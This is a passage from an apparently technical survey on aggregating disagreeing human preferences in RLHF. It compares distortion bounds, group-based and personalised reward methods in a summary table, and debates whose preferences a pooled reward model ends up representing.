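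Gölz and colleagues provide the clearest theoretical comparison. They measure distortion, which is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β, the same for every user, sets how sharply answers respond to them. The equilibrium method's distortion is

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

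which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 5 when β is 10. For large β, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as high. It can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model fits the pairs that people compared most often, and the policy may have to choose between options that they rarely compared.

If each user answers only one query, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than the equilibrium method's. To see why, suppose β = 10 and 9% of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 91% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.02. The small group's near-certain votes for A balance the large group's weak preference against it, so users split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of options. The answers therefore don't reveal that A's average utility is about five times that of any other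 option.

Knowing something about each user helps. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the equilibrium method to groups that a designer names in advance and that may overlap. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of memberships, which is too many to learn separately, so the algorithm trains one policy that takes a user's memberships as input. It guarantees that within every group, no fixed alternative beats this policy by much on average. The guarantee depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so for the same guarantee, a group with 4% of users needs ten times as many comparisons overall as a group with 40%.

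They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The group therefore got roughly 93% of the utility that its best single choice would have given, compared with 78% under NLHF. However, people didn't make the comparisons themselves, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing a response.

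### How the methods compare

The table applies each method to the 60/40 crowd and lists the users behind its most direct evidence.

| Method | Result for the 60/40 crowd | What the program must know about users | Users in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's reward | A for everyone | Nothing | Simulated |
| One reward per group | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Who gave each answer | Simulated (large gain); 21 real annotators (about one point) |
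| Distribution, ranked by its low end | B, if other queries reveal how much users object | Nothing | Real annotators following two sets of instructions |
| Worst-off group first | Anything from always A to always B | Who gave each answer | Groups constructed from film reviews |
| Adapting to each user | A or B, depending on the user | Some of that user's answers | Synthetic data and real human decisions |
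| Equilibrium policy | A for everyone | Nothing | None; the guarantee is mathematical |
| Equilibrium policy with known groups | A for the 60%, B for the 40%, if the named groups match | Group memberships | Real ratings, simulated comparisons |

None of these studies tests all the methods on the same people, and their measures differ. A designer therefore can't choose a method by comparing the 21 points that Gopinadh and colleagues gained with separate rewards to the 0.20 by which Brodkey and colleagues reduced distortion.

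### Whose preferences count

A single shared reward makes most sense when disagreement is mostly error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled preferences ranks options by average utility if users' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Chua and colleagues criticise single rewards but accept them as reasonable when disagreement is noise.

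Splitting users who share one reward into groups would do harm. When 15 users are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right on 95% of queries, but if a program divides them into five groups of three, each group's majority is right on only 78%. Five policies also need five times as many test comparisons as one, and faults are easiest to miss in the smallest group's policy.

Critics reply that aggregation hides a decision about whose preferences count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every training objective of this kind is in effect a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. When an engineer pools the answers of the 60/40 crowd, the trained policy behaves as if a small gain for the majority outweighs a large loss for the minority, although the engineer never decided that it should.

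When users are almost evenly split, the learned reward can be arbitrary, because a slightly different sample of annotators could reverse it. One example is a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Opinion also differed by ethnicity and region. Chua and colleagues, who cite the survey, argue that there is no hidden national preference for a reward model to recover from such answers.

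This criticism is strongest when the groups are stable, the losing side loses a lot, and the developer claims to represent the public. It is much weaker for the walking robot, whose designers had already chosen its goal.

Maximising average utility gives more weight to people with intense preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Protecting the worst-off group requires someone to define the groups and choose a zero point for each group's utility. Giving each user a personal reward doesn't settle what the agent should refuse to do for anyone. Lin and Brown's split between a personal reward and a shared safety reward allows a compromise, but someone still has to decide which preferences belong in the shared reward.
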